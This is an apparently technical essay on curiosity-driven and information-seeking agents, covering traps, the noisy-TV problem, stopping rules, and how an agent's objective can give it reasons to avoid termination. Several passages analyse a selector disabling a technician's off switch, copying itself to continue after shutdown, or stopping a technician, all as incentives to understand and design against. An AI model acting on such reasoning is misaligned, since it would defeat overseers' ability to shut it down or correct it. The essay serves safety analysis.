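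*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a theorem that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It covers asymptotically optimal agents, which in every computable environment eventually do as well as anyone could from the position they have reached. (In the strong version the agent's performance converges to the optimum, and in the weak version it does so on average over time.) The theorem assumes that the true environment never restarts and that no course of action in it brings near-maximal reward forever, which the paper calls the No Heaven assumption. Then, for any event one can define, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. Incapacity is also a loss, because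 in the real world an agent that cannot even destroy itself can do very little.

The proof uses a lemma called Try Everything. Suppose the agent gave up on some course of action after a thousand attempts. Some computable environment has looked exactly like the real one so far, but in it attempt number 1,001 leads to maximal reward forever. An agent that must do well in every computable environment therefore has to try again, and the same argument applies after every further attempt. The agent thus tries every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses destroys it with probability at least ε each time, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ, which tends to zero as N grows.

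The theorem does cover agents that explore by seeking information. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents one of them, Inq, which pursues reward but interrupts that pursuit with expeditions chosen for their expected information gain. Another, BayesExp, explores in bursts using KL-KSA's rule. Both end up destroyed or incapacitated even without the No Heaven assumption.

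These results are compatible because an agent can avoid only the traps that it has some reason to expect. Suppose a selector has nothing to study but a hundred unlabeled switches. Flipping a switch gives it one bit of information, and it believes that each switch has a 1% chance of cutting the power for good. It would leave alone any switch that it knew to be fatal and uninformative. But with ninety-nine others still to flip, it expects about 63 more bits, so a 1% risk of losing them lowers its expected total by 0.63 bits, which is less than the one bit it gains by flipping the switch. The same reasoning leads it to keep flipping, and although it plans optimally given what it knows, it has only a 37% chance of reaching the end of the row.

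An asymptotically optimal agent also has to keep returning to hopeless experiments. KL-KSA, a pure knowledge-seeker, can leave them alone because it weighs the information it expects from an action against what it could lose. Inq has a further weakness because it plans expeditions of every length. It can spend up to half of its steps on one-step expeditions, and when planning these it gives no weight to the experiments that destruction would prevent.

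Surviving can also lead an agent to underestimate the danger. Suppose a selector starts with even odds between no risk of dying and a 10% risk at every step. After surviving ten steps it gives the risky case a probability of 26%, and after twenty steps 11%, even if the risk is real. It can never record its own death, which would be strong evidence for the risky case. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a general version of this for AIXI, whose estimated chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to zero even in a dangerous environment. AIXI may still expect actions it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, to be fatal.

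An agent can get its knowledge of traps from someone else. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when the expected information gain is higher. They prove that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's and that it hands over control less and less often. Because the guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, the mentor has to know which experiments to avoid.

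### Game-playing agents that avoid dying

The closest experimental evidence comes from curiosity-driven reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its own prediction errors. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing them the score. The reward at each step was the agent's own model's error in predicting the result of its action.

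Burda and colleagues also withheld the signal that a game had ended. An agent that gets any positive reward for each step will try to prolong the game if its rewards stop at death. In the game Breakout, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. To rule out this effect, they included rewards from the next game in the agent's expected future reward. Death then became "just another transition", which the agent would avoid only if it was boring.

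The agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death sends an agent back to the start of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as play goes on, and losing the last life restores the uniform wall. In a version of Pong in which one curious agent controlled both paddles, the rallies grew so long that they eventually broke the game software.

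This is evidence that an agent with no reward for survival can learn to protect its access to new observations. It is weaker evidence about termination, because a restart takes away only the agent's current position. Suppose that in the securing example each accident, instead of ending the campaign, forces the selector to spend its next step repeating old work. Testing throughout then yields 5.5 bits in six steps, compared with 5 for securing first, and securing first becomes worthwhile only in campaigns of at least 12 steps. The evidence is also limited because the reward in these games was prediction error, not information about a fixed target.

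*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), by Burda, Edwards and colleagues, comes closer to testing termination itself. It compares curious agents that count future rewards only until "game over" with agents that also count rewards from later games. They played Montezuma's Revenge, whose first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles. The reward was again a prediction error, this time from predicting the output of a fixed random neural network. This error is large for unfamiliar scenes. The agents had no access to the score. Those that counted rewards past "game over" found more rooms, and one run found 21.

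Burda and colleagues had predicted this with the example of Alice, a player attempting a tricky maneuver to reach a suspected secret room. If her future value drops to exactly zero when she fails, she may become too risk-averse to try, even though the real consequence of failing is the tedium of replaying the early part of the game. The result fits the Bellman equation, in which a permanent end eliminates all future value and a restart only delays it. But the comparison measured rooms and scores, not how often the agents took deadly risks, so greater caution is a possible explanation that was not directly observed.

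In the same work, agents trained on both score and curiosity often collected the rewards they could reach reliably and then kept interacting with hazards, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in an agent's experience. The same curiosity objective can thus lead agents both to avoid dying and to stay near things that could kill them.

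### When ending the campaign costs nothing

Whether a selector has a reason to avoid being switched off depends on whose information its objective counts. If the objective counts all the information in the campaign's record, whoever adds it, and an equally good successor will continue that record, switching the selector off loses no information. A successor with a better instrument can even give the selector a reason to bring the handover about. Suppose six steps remain, the selector would add one bit per step, and the successor would add three. If the handover takes one step, the record grows by 15 bits instead of 6. If the objective counts only what the selector itself learns, the successor's work adds nothing to it, so the selector has a reason to keep running.

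If an agent's objective counts a successor's work, the agent still has an incentive to protect the campaign, but it may do so by making a copy of itself. Cohen and colleagues raise a related problem for their own theorem. An agent may arrange for a copy to continue elsewhere after the original stops receiving observations, which makes it unclear whether the agent has been destroyed.

Shutdown can also be an experiment. A laboratory might want to know whether its emergency cutoff works, and the only way to find out may be to trigger it. Suppose the answer is worth 3 bits, the test ends the campaign, and the result goes into a record that the objective counts. With six secured steps left, running the cutoff test immediately yields 3 bits, while running five ordinary tests first yields 8 in total. The selector has a reason to be shut down, but only at the end. If the result counts only once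 the selector has updated its own beliefs, and it never runs again, the shutdown is worth nothing to it.

A selector may also have an incentive to terminate because of how its designers score it. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative, because death is equivalent to receiving zero reward forever. Expected information gain is never negative, so a selector that maximizes it has no reason to seek termination as such. A penalty for each step can change this. If each test yields 1 bit and each step carries a penalty equivalent to 1.2 bits, six steps score −1.2, while stopping immediately scores 0. The selector then has a reason to end the campaign, unless it can idle without penalty.

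The same can happen without any charge. Suppose a designer scores the search for a contaminated batch by subtracting the remaining bits of uncertainty after each test. This rewards quick learning when the campaign's length is fixed. If three pooled tests leave 2 bits, then 1, then 0, the total is −3. But if the selector can stop the campaign before the first test, and scoring stops too, its total is 0, which is higher even though it has learned nothing.

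Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that if a history can end early, someone has to decide what value to give a history that does. This choice matters for the entropy-seeking agent, whose utility, −ρ(h), is always negative. If death ended the history and scored zero, the agent would do better by dying. In Ring and Orseau's model, however, the agent has a reason to survive, because observations continue after the environment has replaced its program, and the simpleton would rule out fewer possible environments.

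## Does the incentive stop once there is nothing left to learn?

A selector looking for one contaminated batch among eight can gain at most 3 bits. Once it has them, keeping the laboratory running adds nothing to its objective, so its incentive to avoid termination ends. Many targets do not run out of information in this way, and even when the total is limited, noisy tests can leave the selector with a small incentive to continue.

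### A ceiling on what a fixed target can yield

Suppose the target θ never changes and has finitely many possible values. The total information of a campaign is then

I(θ; h_T) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | h_T)] ≤ H(θ)

because the entropy of such a target is never negative. The same argument applies partway through a campaign. However many steps remain, and whatever the physical state, Vₙ(b, s) is at most H(b), the entropy of the current belief state. An instrument, a spare dose of reagent or a longer campaign is worth only the difference it makes to V, so it can't be worth more than the remaining entropy either.

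The value of survival usually falls faster than the entropy does. In the earlier case, the campaign has a 10% chance of ending after each step, each test reads one bit, and one step of securing removes the risk. Suppose the selector also has time to spare, so securing doesn't displace a test.

| Bits still unread | Testing at risk | Securing first | Value of securing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.44 bits | 4 bits | 0.56 bits |
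| 3 | 2.71 bits | 3 bits | 0.29 bits |
| 2 | 1.90 bits | 2 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Halving the unread bits from four to two cuts the value of securing by more than four-fifths, because fewer bits are at stake and the remaining tests are exposed to the danger for less time. When only one bit is left, securing is worth nothing, since the selector can read that bit before the next chance of termination. If securing used up materials worth 0.2 bits, the selector would secure with three or four bits unread but not with two. With a hundred bits unread, securing is worth about 90 bits.

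The decline need not be steady if the tests are noisy. Suppose two batches remain, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If an assay that errs one time in ten then favors the less likely batch, the odds become even and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The value of staying in operation can rise with it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, notes that the information an agent expects to gain can go up from one step to the next, with no bound on the change. But large reversals are unlikely. Entropy never rises on average, so, by Ville's inequality, a selector with 0.1 bits of uncertainty left has at most a 10% chance of ever returning to 1 bit, if its model is right.

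### Measuring a continuous quantity

The ceiling disappears when the target is a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, because no finite number of bits specifies it exactly. Suppose the prior is normal and each measurement has independent normal noise with the same spread as the prior. After n measurements the variance of the selector's beliefs has shrunk by a factor of 1 + n, and the information gained is

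I = ½ log₂(1 + n)

This reaches 1 bit after 3 measurements, 2 bits after 15 and 4 bits after 255, and reaching 10 bits would take more than a million. Each measurement adds less information than the one before, but the total has no limit. *Planning to Be Surprised* (Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber, 2011) gives a similar example, in which the information from repeatedly flipping a coin of unknown bias grows without limit, with the logarithm of the number of flips.

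A selector still has an incentive to survive when the total information it can gain grows only slowly. With a thousand steps and the same 10% risk after each, it gains about 1.5 bits on average by measuring at risk and 5 by securing first. The incentive can remain substantial even when the next experiment would add almost nothing. If the selector has already taken 255 measurements and has another thousand steps, the next measurement would yield only 0.003 bits, but securing first would yield 1.15 bits over the rest of the campaign, compared with 0.03 for measuring at risk.

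A designer can restore the limit on total information by asking for less precision. If the target is the temperature rounded to the nearest tenth of the prior's standard deviation, its entropy is about 5.4 bits, and no campaign can yield more than that.

### Targets that change

A changing target can supply new information for as long as the campaign lasts. If a switch is set at random before every test, each reading gives one new bit. A selector that has already read a million settings then gains as much from securing the campaign as one that has just started, if both have the same number of steps left. Slow change has the same effect on a smaller scale, since a switch with a 1% chance of flipping between readings gives 0.08 bits per reading indefinitely.

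Asking about a specific date avoids this. If the question is which batch was contaminated on the first of March, the answer stays the same even if other batches become contaminated in April. Later contamination is relevant to the selector only if it helps determine what happened in March.

Sun and colleagues interpret the discount factor in reinforcement learning, which gives later rewards less weight, as the chance that the agent can stay after each step. For the coin, any constant risk of leaving makes the expected total finite. They also imagine a row of gambling machines in which machine number n has n possible outcomes with unknown odds, so the agent can learn more from machines further along the row. If the number of machines within reach grows fast enough, the expected total is infinite at any constant risk of leaving below 100%. They conclude that the calculation makes sense only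 if the environment's total information content, or the rate at which it grows, is bounded.

The selector may also be able to change its target. Suppose it has read all four switches in its original target and can use a step to add four more. If the objective counts information about whatever is currently in the target, this step raises the value of the remaining campaign from 0 bits to 4, but the step adds no value if the objective counts only information about the original switches. A designer who wants the incentive to run out therefore has to prevent the selector from changing the target that the objective uses.

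That restriction can conflict with good science, because researchers often find that their list of hypotheses was too short. Suppose the selector has identified the contaminated batch among eight, assuming there is only one. It then learns that there is a 10% chance that a second batch is contaminated, with each of the other seven equally likely. This creates 0.75 bits of uncertainty, so the campaign has value again. A selector that could not revise its hypotheses would still treat the question as settled.

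### Priors with infinite entropy

Even a fixed target can have infinite entropy if it has infinitely many possible values. This matters for knowledge-seeking agents, whose target is the whole environment. Orseau and colleagues allowed KL-KSA any prior, but focused on one based on Ray Solomonoff's universal prior. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses a version that gives each environment ν a weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν.

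This prior has infinite entropy. For every whole number n there is an environment that shows n ones and then only zeros. Some computable probability distributions over the whole numbers have infinite entropy, such as one with probabilities proportional to 1/(n log² n) from n = 2 onward. The universal prior gives the environment for each n at least a fixed fraction of the probability that this distribution gives n, so the prior's entropy is infinite too. It stays infinite after any finite record of observations, because infinitely many environments still fit the record and can continue in equally varied ways.

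Identifying any environment ν takes only a finite number of bits, about K(ν), but the expected total is infinite because the prior spreads some of its probability over environments that take ever more bits to identify. An agent that looks ahead without limit therefore can't rank two plans that are both expected to yield infinitely many bits.

Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by giving the agent a finite lifetime, in which it can make only finitely many observations. In their definition the lifetime can depend on the current time, so its end can move later as time passes. If it always extends another thousand steps, the agent always has another thousand steps to protect. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* lists two remedies for an infinite horizon: discounting later information or, for an agent that seeks information gain, choosing a prior with finite entropy.

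Cohen and colleagues chose the second remedy for Inq, their reward-seeking agent that explores for information. They changed the weights to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)), with ε > 0, which shrinks the weight of complicated environments just enough to make the entropy finite. They then proved that Inq's probability of exploring tends to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn. They give the same reason why BayesExp, which explores only when the expected gain exceeds a shrinking threshold, does so less and less often. Exploration may still never stop, because an agent can explore infinitely often even as its chance of exploring at any given step tends to zero. The finite amount to learn can also be very large, because the entropy grows without limit as ε approaches zero.

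### Bounded and satiable objectives

An objective is bounded if its total can't exceed some fixed amount. It is satiable if the selector can fully meet it, after which further action adds nothing. For example, the objective of reading four switches with exact tests is both bounded and satiable. Noisy tests can make an objective bounded but not satiable.

Suppose a single batch is equally likely to be contaminated or clean, and the assay errs independently one time in ten. Testing can reveal at most 1 bit in total about which it is. If the first four results agree, the remaining uncertainty after each test is 0.47, 0.095, 0.015 and 0.002 bits. It never reaches zero, because the results could all be errors. A fifth test would yield 0.0004 bits on average, so if testing is free, the selector runs it because the expected gain is still above zero.

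The selector would secure the campaign for even a small gain if it could do so without giving anything up. The size of the gain matters only relative to what the selector gives up to get it, so dividing the whole objective by a million would not change its choices. A bounded objective can therefore still lead to harmful action. If disabling a technician's switch removes the risk of termination, and the objective includes no penalty for disabling it, the selector would do so to gain 0.002 bits just as it would to gain 4.

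The bound does help a designer who can identify the harmful action in advance and penalize it. If the target holds 4 bits, a penalty of more than 4 bits for disabling the switch outweighs any information the selector could gain. For the continuous quantity, a penalty of 10 bits is enough for a campaign of up to a million measurements. If the switch is reset before every test, no fixed penalty is enough for campaigns of every length.

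A selector that has read every switch expects to gain zero bits whether it keeps running or is shut down, so its objective gives it no reason to resist shutdown. The objective gives it no reason to accept shutdown either, so it could keep running, or continue an old plan to protect itself, without losing anything. Even a small penalty for each step breaks the tie in favor of stopping.

### Charging for each experiment

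A penalty for each measurement can also end a campaign that would otherwise continue indefinitely. Suppose the selector's objective subtracts 0.01 bits for each measurement of the continuous quantity. The 71st measurement adds slightly more than 0.01 bits and the 72nd slightly less, so the selector stops after 71 measurements, having gained 3.08 bits. The penalty may not end the campaign if the target keeps changing, because a selector that gains one new bit at every step will continue as long as the penalty is less than one bit per step.

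Most work on planned campaigns fixes the number of experiments in advance. Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, instead let the selector decide after each result whether to stop. One of their test problems has a continuous target with a normal prior and a much more precise instrument than in the example above, so n experiments yield ½ ln(1 + 81n) nats. Subtracting a charge for each experiment gives these scores, in nats:

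| Charge per experiment | Stop after 1 | Stop after 2 | Stop after 3 | Stop after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.203 | 2.547 | 2.749 | 2.892 |
| 0.25 | 1.953 | 2.047 | 1.999 | 1.892 |
| 0.5 | 1.703 | 1.547 | 1.249 | 0.892 |

When experiments are free, they continue to the limit of four. With a charge of 0.25, it is best to stop after two, and with a charge of 0.5, after one.

In this problem, comparing the next experiment's gain with the penalty for running it would give the right answer, because returns always diminish. That comparison fails when preparation matters. If each step carries a penalty of 1.1 bits in the laboratory with four unread switches and an instrument that reads three at a time, a basic test has a net loss of 0.1 bits and building the instrument has a net loss of 1.1. A rule that looks only one step ahead therefore stops immediately, although building the instrument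 and then reading three switches has a net gain of 0.8 bits.

Cheng and Huan proved that, for a given rule for choosing experiments, the best time to stop is when stopping is worth at least as much as continuing, counting all later experiments. Before then, continuing is worth more, and the selector would lose the difference if someone else ended the campaign. Under an optimal stopping rule, the selector therefore has a reason to avoid termination that lasts until it would choose to stop.

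Charges also reduce the incentive before that moment. If the charge is 0.2 bits for every step, including the securing step, then securing is worth 0.25 bits with four bits unread and 0.03 with three, and it is not worthwhile with two. If the charge is half a bit per step, the selector doesn't secure at all for a four-bit target, but it still does for a ten-bit target, where securing comes out 1.24 bits ahead.

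Training may not find the right stopping point. Cheng and Huan report that a selector that chooses poor experiments early in training can underestimate the value of continuing. It then stops too soon and never runs the later experiments that would correct the estimate. As a remedy, they override many of its stopping decisions during early training. Because early stopping can result from this training failure, it is weak evidence that a selector's objective gives it no reason to continue.

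### Stopping at a level of confidence

A designer could instead ask for a fixed level of confidence. Cheng and Huan criticize fixed thresholds for not accounting for what later experiments could add. In one of their illustrations, the same threshold stops one campaign too early and lets another run past its best stopping point. But a threshold helps limit the incentive to survive because the selector can meet it even with noisy tests.

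How the incentive changes during a campaign depends on what the designer rewards. In the single-batch example, where the assay errs one time in ten, suppose the selector earns its whole reward for reaching 99% confidence. Two agreeing results bring it to 98.8%. If the campaign ended there, a selector maximizing information would miss less than a tenth of the original bit, but this one would earn nothing. Its incentive to survive therefore stays strong until it reaches 99% and then disappears.

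A third agreeing result brings the confidence to 99.9%. If the designer gives the reward at that moment, further tests can't change it. If the reward depends on the confidence at the end of the campaign, the selector has a reason to avoid further evidence, because another test has about a 10% chance of pushing the confidence back below 99%.

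## Will an information seeker feed itself noise or novelty of its own making?

A switch that resets before every test gives a selector something new to learn at each step. Images on a screen that shows random images are also unpredictable, but watching them teaches the selector nothing about the next image or anything else. Whether a selector would spend its campaign watching the screen depends on how its reward measures information.

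### The noisy-TV problem

An agent rewarded for prediction error, as in the Atari experiments, usually moves on to new places, because the error falls as a place becomes familiar. But random images keep the error high however long the agent watches, so the reward never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991.

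Burda and colleagues did not see the problem in the games where their curious agents learned to avoid dying, so they built a test for it. They started agents in a maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while agents that also got a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. Burda and colleagues then added a TV to the maze and an action that changed the channel at random. The curious agents learned far more slowly, although in long runs some still came to reach the goal consistently. Because these agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, the test doesn't show how agents driven by curiosity alone would have behaved.

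One version of the agent summarized each image using features trained to reveal which action the agent had just taken, so the features mostly left out things the agent could not affect. These features could filter out a TV that flickers by itself, but when the agent has a remote control, the images depend on its actions, and the TV slowed this version too.

Random network distillation, the method from the Montezuma's Revenge experiments, rewards unfamiliar images. Every random image is unfamiliar, so the method rewards noise even though it doesn't require the agent to predict random events. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it in a 3D maze where the agent carries the TV and can watch it at any time, and watching TV brought the highest curiosity rewards.

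Burda and colleagues point out that the same problem arises without true randomness when a model is too weak, or observes too little of its surroundings, to predict a perfectly regular process.

### Four rewards for one die

Suppose a selector's target is a set of hidden switches, each equally likely to be on or off. It can read a switch, throw a die that it knows to be fair, or throw a weighted die that always lands on the same face, though the selector doesn't know which. Neither die has anything to do with the switches. Four rewards score these actions differently:

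- Prediction error is −log₂ of the probability that the selector's model gave to what happened.
- Outcome entropy is how unpredictable the model expects the outcome to be.
- Learning progress, which Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, is the fall in prediction error as the model learns.
- Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the switches.

| Action | Prediction error | Outcome entropy | Learning progress | Information gain |
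|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an unread switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Throw the fair die | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Throw the weighted die once | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 2.58 bits | 0 bits |
| Throw the weighted die again | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Each throw of a fair die has an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. A selector rewarded for prediction error or outcome entropy would therefore keep throwing the die and never read a switch. Rewarding expected information gain about the switches avoids this, because knowing the switches would not make the die any more predictable, so a throw gives no information about them.

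Prediction error and outcome entropy are equal on average only when the model is right. If the model gives a fair die a 95% chance of landing on six and a 1% chance of landing on each other face, its expected outcome entropy is 0.40 bits, but its average prediction error is 5.5 bits. A selector that ranks experiments by expected entropy would then choose the switches, while one trained on actual prediction errors would learn to choose the die.

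The weighted die shows how learning progress differs from information about the target. Learning progress rewards discovering any regularity, even one unrelated to the switches. One throw reveals all there is to learn from this die, but a laboratory has many other irrelevant regularities.

Learning progress is also hard to measure. A simple method compares the model's error on one outcome before and after training on it. Suppose each throw of the fair die moves the model's probabilities a tenth of the way toward the face that came up. That face's probability rises from 1/6 to 1/4, so the measured error falls by 0.58 bits, although the next throw is no easier to predict. If the model keeps learning at this rate, the method will record false progress at every throw.

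None of these distractions requires a long horizon. A one-step selector next to the die makes the same mistake, since a throw produces entropy immediately. Planning ahead makes the die attractive from farther away. If the die is three steps away and the selector could instead read one switch per step, a selector that maximizes outcome entropy over the whole campaign walks to the die when it has at least five steps left. This is the same threshold as for building an instrument, with the walk counted as preparation. Such a selector also has a lasting reason to avoid termination, because every further throw produces more entropy.

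### Knowledge-seeking agents near a source of noise

Orseau and colleagues showed that noise distracts knowledge-seeking agents that seek entropy but does not distract KL-KSA, which seeks information gain. An observation changes KL-KSA's probabilities over possible environments only if some environments made it more likely than others did. If they all give each face of a die a probability of 1/6, a throw leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

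*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, shows the difference in a small grid world. A tile next to the agent's starting position produces uniformly random observations. Two entropy-seeking agents stayed at the tile and stopped exploring, while the information-gain agent ignored it and explored normally. The environment was designed to trap the entropy-seekers, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't show how often such traps would arise.

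What counts as noise depends on which environments the agent considers possible. Suppose an agent throwing a six-sided die considers only deterministic environments, each of which fixes the sequence of faces in advance, and it thinks every sequence is equally likely. Each throw then rules out five-sixths of the remaining sequences, which gives the agent 2.58 bits of information about the environment. Maximizing information gain would therefore not stop this agent from finding the die endlessly informative.

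Uncertainty about whether something is noise has a weaker effect. Suppose a selector assigns a 90% probability to a stream of bits being random and a 10% probability to it being a fixed recording of ten bits, with all recordings equally likely. If the recording is part of its target, each of the first ten bits yields 0.1 bits of information. The selector would read an unread switch first, but it would watch the stream if no other experiment yielded more information.

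In *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) studied a Bayesian learner whose observations equal an unknown function plus random noise of constant variance. They proved that, under standard conditions, the information gained from another observation tends to zero as data accumulate. Prediction error is not guaranteed to do the same. They also fitted a model to data that were noisier in some regions than in others. In the noisiest region, where the model had plenty of data, the predicted entropy was highest but the estimated information gain stayed low.

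### Estimating information with several models

The exact information gain about a large neural network's parameters takes too much computation to calculate, so researchers often train several models, called an ensemble, and reward the agent for going where they disagree. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) uses the variance of the models' predictions as the reward. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez, 2019) takes the entropy of the averaged prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions. This difference equals the expected information gain if the ensemble correctly represents what the agent knows.

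If all the models give each face of a die a probability of 1/6, the difference is zero. But suppose, after a few throws, one model assigns a probability of 1/2 to a six and another assigns 1/2 to a one, with 1/10 for each remaining face. The difference is then 0.21 bits, even though the die is fair. More throws will bring the models into agreement, but until then the agent has an incentive to keep throwing the die.

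The choice of disagreement measure matters too. Two models that agree a die is fair will usually produce different faces if each simulates a throw. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) warns that the variance across an ensemble's predictions can mix noise with lack of knowledge, and instead uses an entropy difference like that of Shyam and colleagues.

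Experiments suggest that ensembles resist noise but are not immune to it. When Shyam and colleagues put a noisy trap at one end of a chain of states, their agent still explored, but more slowly. In *CIG* (2026), Joseph, Fechner and colleagues added action-dependent noise to three grid-world puzzle tasks. Five of the seven methods they compared dropped to almost no successes. The two that still succeeded relied only on ensemble disagreement, which Joseph and colleagues describe as immune to such noise by construction.

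Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, got a less favorable result. They adapted Mountain Car, a task in which an agent drives a car in a valley, by adding an action that froze the car and showed a random observation. They divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells, of which the ensemble agent visited 91% without the noise and 61% with it. The claim of immunity holds once a model has learned that the noise is random, but an agent can lose much of its exploration before then.

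Longer training can make disagreement between networks a worse estimate of information. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a case in which a hidden bit affects outcomes in one region, but all the training data come from another region and contain nothing about the bit. Throughout training, the information in an outcome from the unvisited region stayed at 0.53 bits, while the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.33 bits to 0.0005 because they all learned the same compromise between the two possibilities. A system that used disagreement to choose experiments would pass over the informative one.

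Disagreement between models can also overstate how much remains to be learned. Young proved that in linear models with more parameters than data, the disagreement can depend on how widely the models' starting values were spread. It can be large even if nothing remains to be learned, so an agent could keep visiting a place because of how its designers initialized its models. A one-step selector is exposed to both errors, since each distorts the value it assigns to the next experiment.

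A planner can count the same information twice only if it plans more than one step ahead. If it doesn't update its simulated beliefs after each simulated reading, it will estimate that reading one switch ten times yields 10 bits, when the true total is 1. Shyam and colleagues report a mistake of this kind, in which their agent planned to loop between pairs of uncertain states instead of visiting many different ones.

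Joseph and colleagues avoid counting the same ensemble disagreement twice by subtracting from each planned step the disagreement that earlier steps in the plan already account for. In one of the grid-world tasks without added noise, their agent succeeded about ten times as often as Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble but scores each step separately. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, Plan2Explore covered less ground when they added noise, while their agent kept nearly all of its coverage.

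### Subtracting the noise

Two recent methods use estimates that take less compute than an ensemble. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to predict how much error will remain at each place once the main model has learned all it can. The reward is the current error minus this prediction. For the fair die, the second network would learn to predict 2.58 bits, which would bring the reward to zero.

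One test of the method used a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary and takes 35,000 steps. The score is the model's average error on the fixed patterns, so lower is better.

| Reward | Final error on the fixed patterns |
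|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, given the patterns | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, given the position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise level | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error stopped visiting the fixed patterns within the first few thousand steps. Its final error was about what a model would get by guessing mid-gray for every pixel. Random network distillation did well when it received only the agent's position, which contains no noise, and badly when it received the patterns.

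One-step learning progress did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the high variance of an estimate based on a single outcome. The false progress in the die example may also contribute, because their version also measures the error on an outcome just after training on it. Random movement is a strong baseline in this grid, which has no walls. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested their method in more complex environments.

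Hou and colleagues measure learning progress in a way that avoids this false progress. A second network estimates the error the previous version of the model would have made, and the reward is this estimate minus the current model's error on a new outcome. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

In their version of Mountain Car, this agent visited 77% of the cells without noise and 67% with it. Noise reduced its coverage much less than it reduced the ensemble agent's, but this agent explored less than the ensemble agent when there was no noise. In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, it visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph, more than any competing method in both cases.

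### Creating uncertainty in order to resolve it

Even a selector with an exact measure of information can keep gaining information if it can randomize part of its target. Suppose the target includes four unread switches and the current face of a die under a cup. The selector knows the face at the start. It can shake the cup, which yields no information, and then look under it, which yields 2.58 bits.

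With two steps left, reading two switches yields 2 bits, while shaking the die and looking at it yields 2.58. With ten steps left, the selector gains the most, 12.9 bits, by shaking and looking five times, so it never reads a switch. A one-step selector reads the switches, because shaking yields nothing immediately. But if a single action both throws the die and shows the result, the one-step selector also throws forever, because each throw yields 2.58 bits and reading a switch yields 1.

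In the two-step version, shaking the cup is a preparatory action, like calibration. Similarly, a laboratory robot whose target is the contents of every vial in the building could fill empty vials at random and then test them. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic, and the noisy-TV experiments don't test it because their agents could see the noise without first taking a step to create it.

Young gives an example in which an observation creates a similar opportunity without adding anything to the target. A sensor reports whether two switches match. Before the report, reading one switch gives no information about the other, but afterwards it reveals both settings. If the target is the settings of the two switches, the total information to be gained is still 2 bits, whatever the order of the observations. Shaking the cup is different because it adds new uncertainty to the target.

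Asking about a specific date prevents the selector from feeding itself noise only if the date has passed. If the target is the face a die will show next Friday, the selector can shake the cup on Thursday and look on Friday. A fixed target also doesn't help if there is always more to learn about it. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a curiosity reward under which an agent would ignore a TV that flips randomly between a few preset images, but could forever watch one that steps through endless new images.

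Another remedy is to score every change in uncertainty, including increases. Shaking the cup then lowers the score by 2.58 bits and looking raises it by the same amount, so repeating the two gains nothing. *BAMDP Shaping* proposes a similar remedy for prediction error, rewarding the agent for changes in the error instead of its level. The error rises when the agent starts watching the noisy TV and falls when it looks away, so the two rewards offset each other.

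This scoring creates a different incentive when the target can change. If a technician shakes the cup just before the campaign ends, the selector loses 2.58 bits that it has no time to recover, so it has a reason to stop the technician or fix the die in place.

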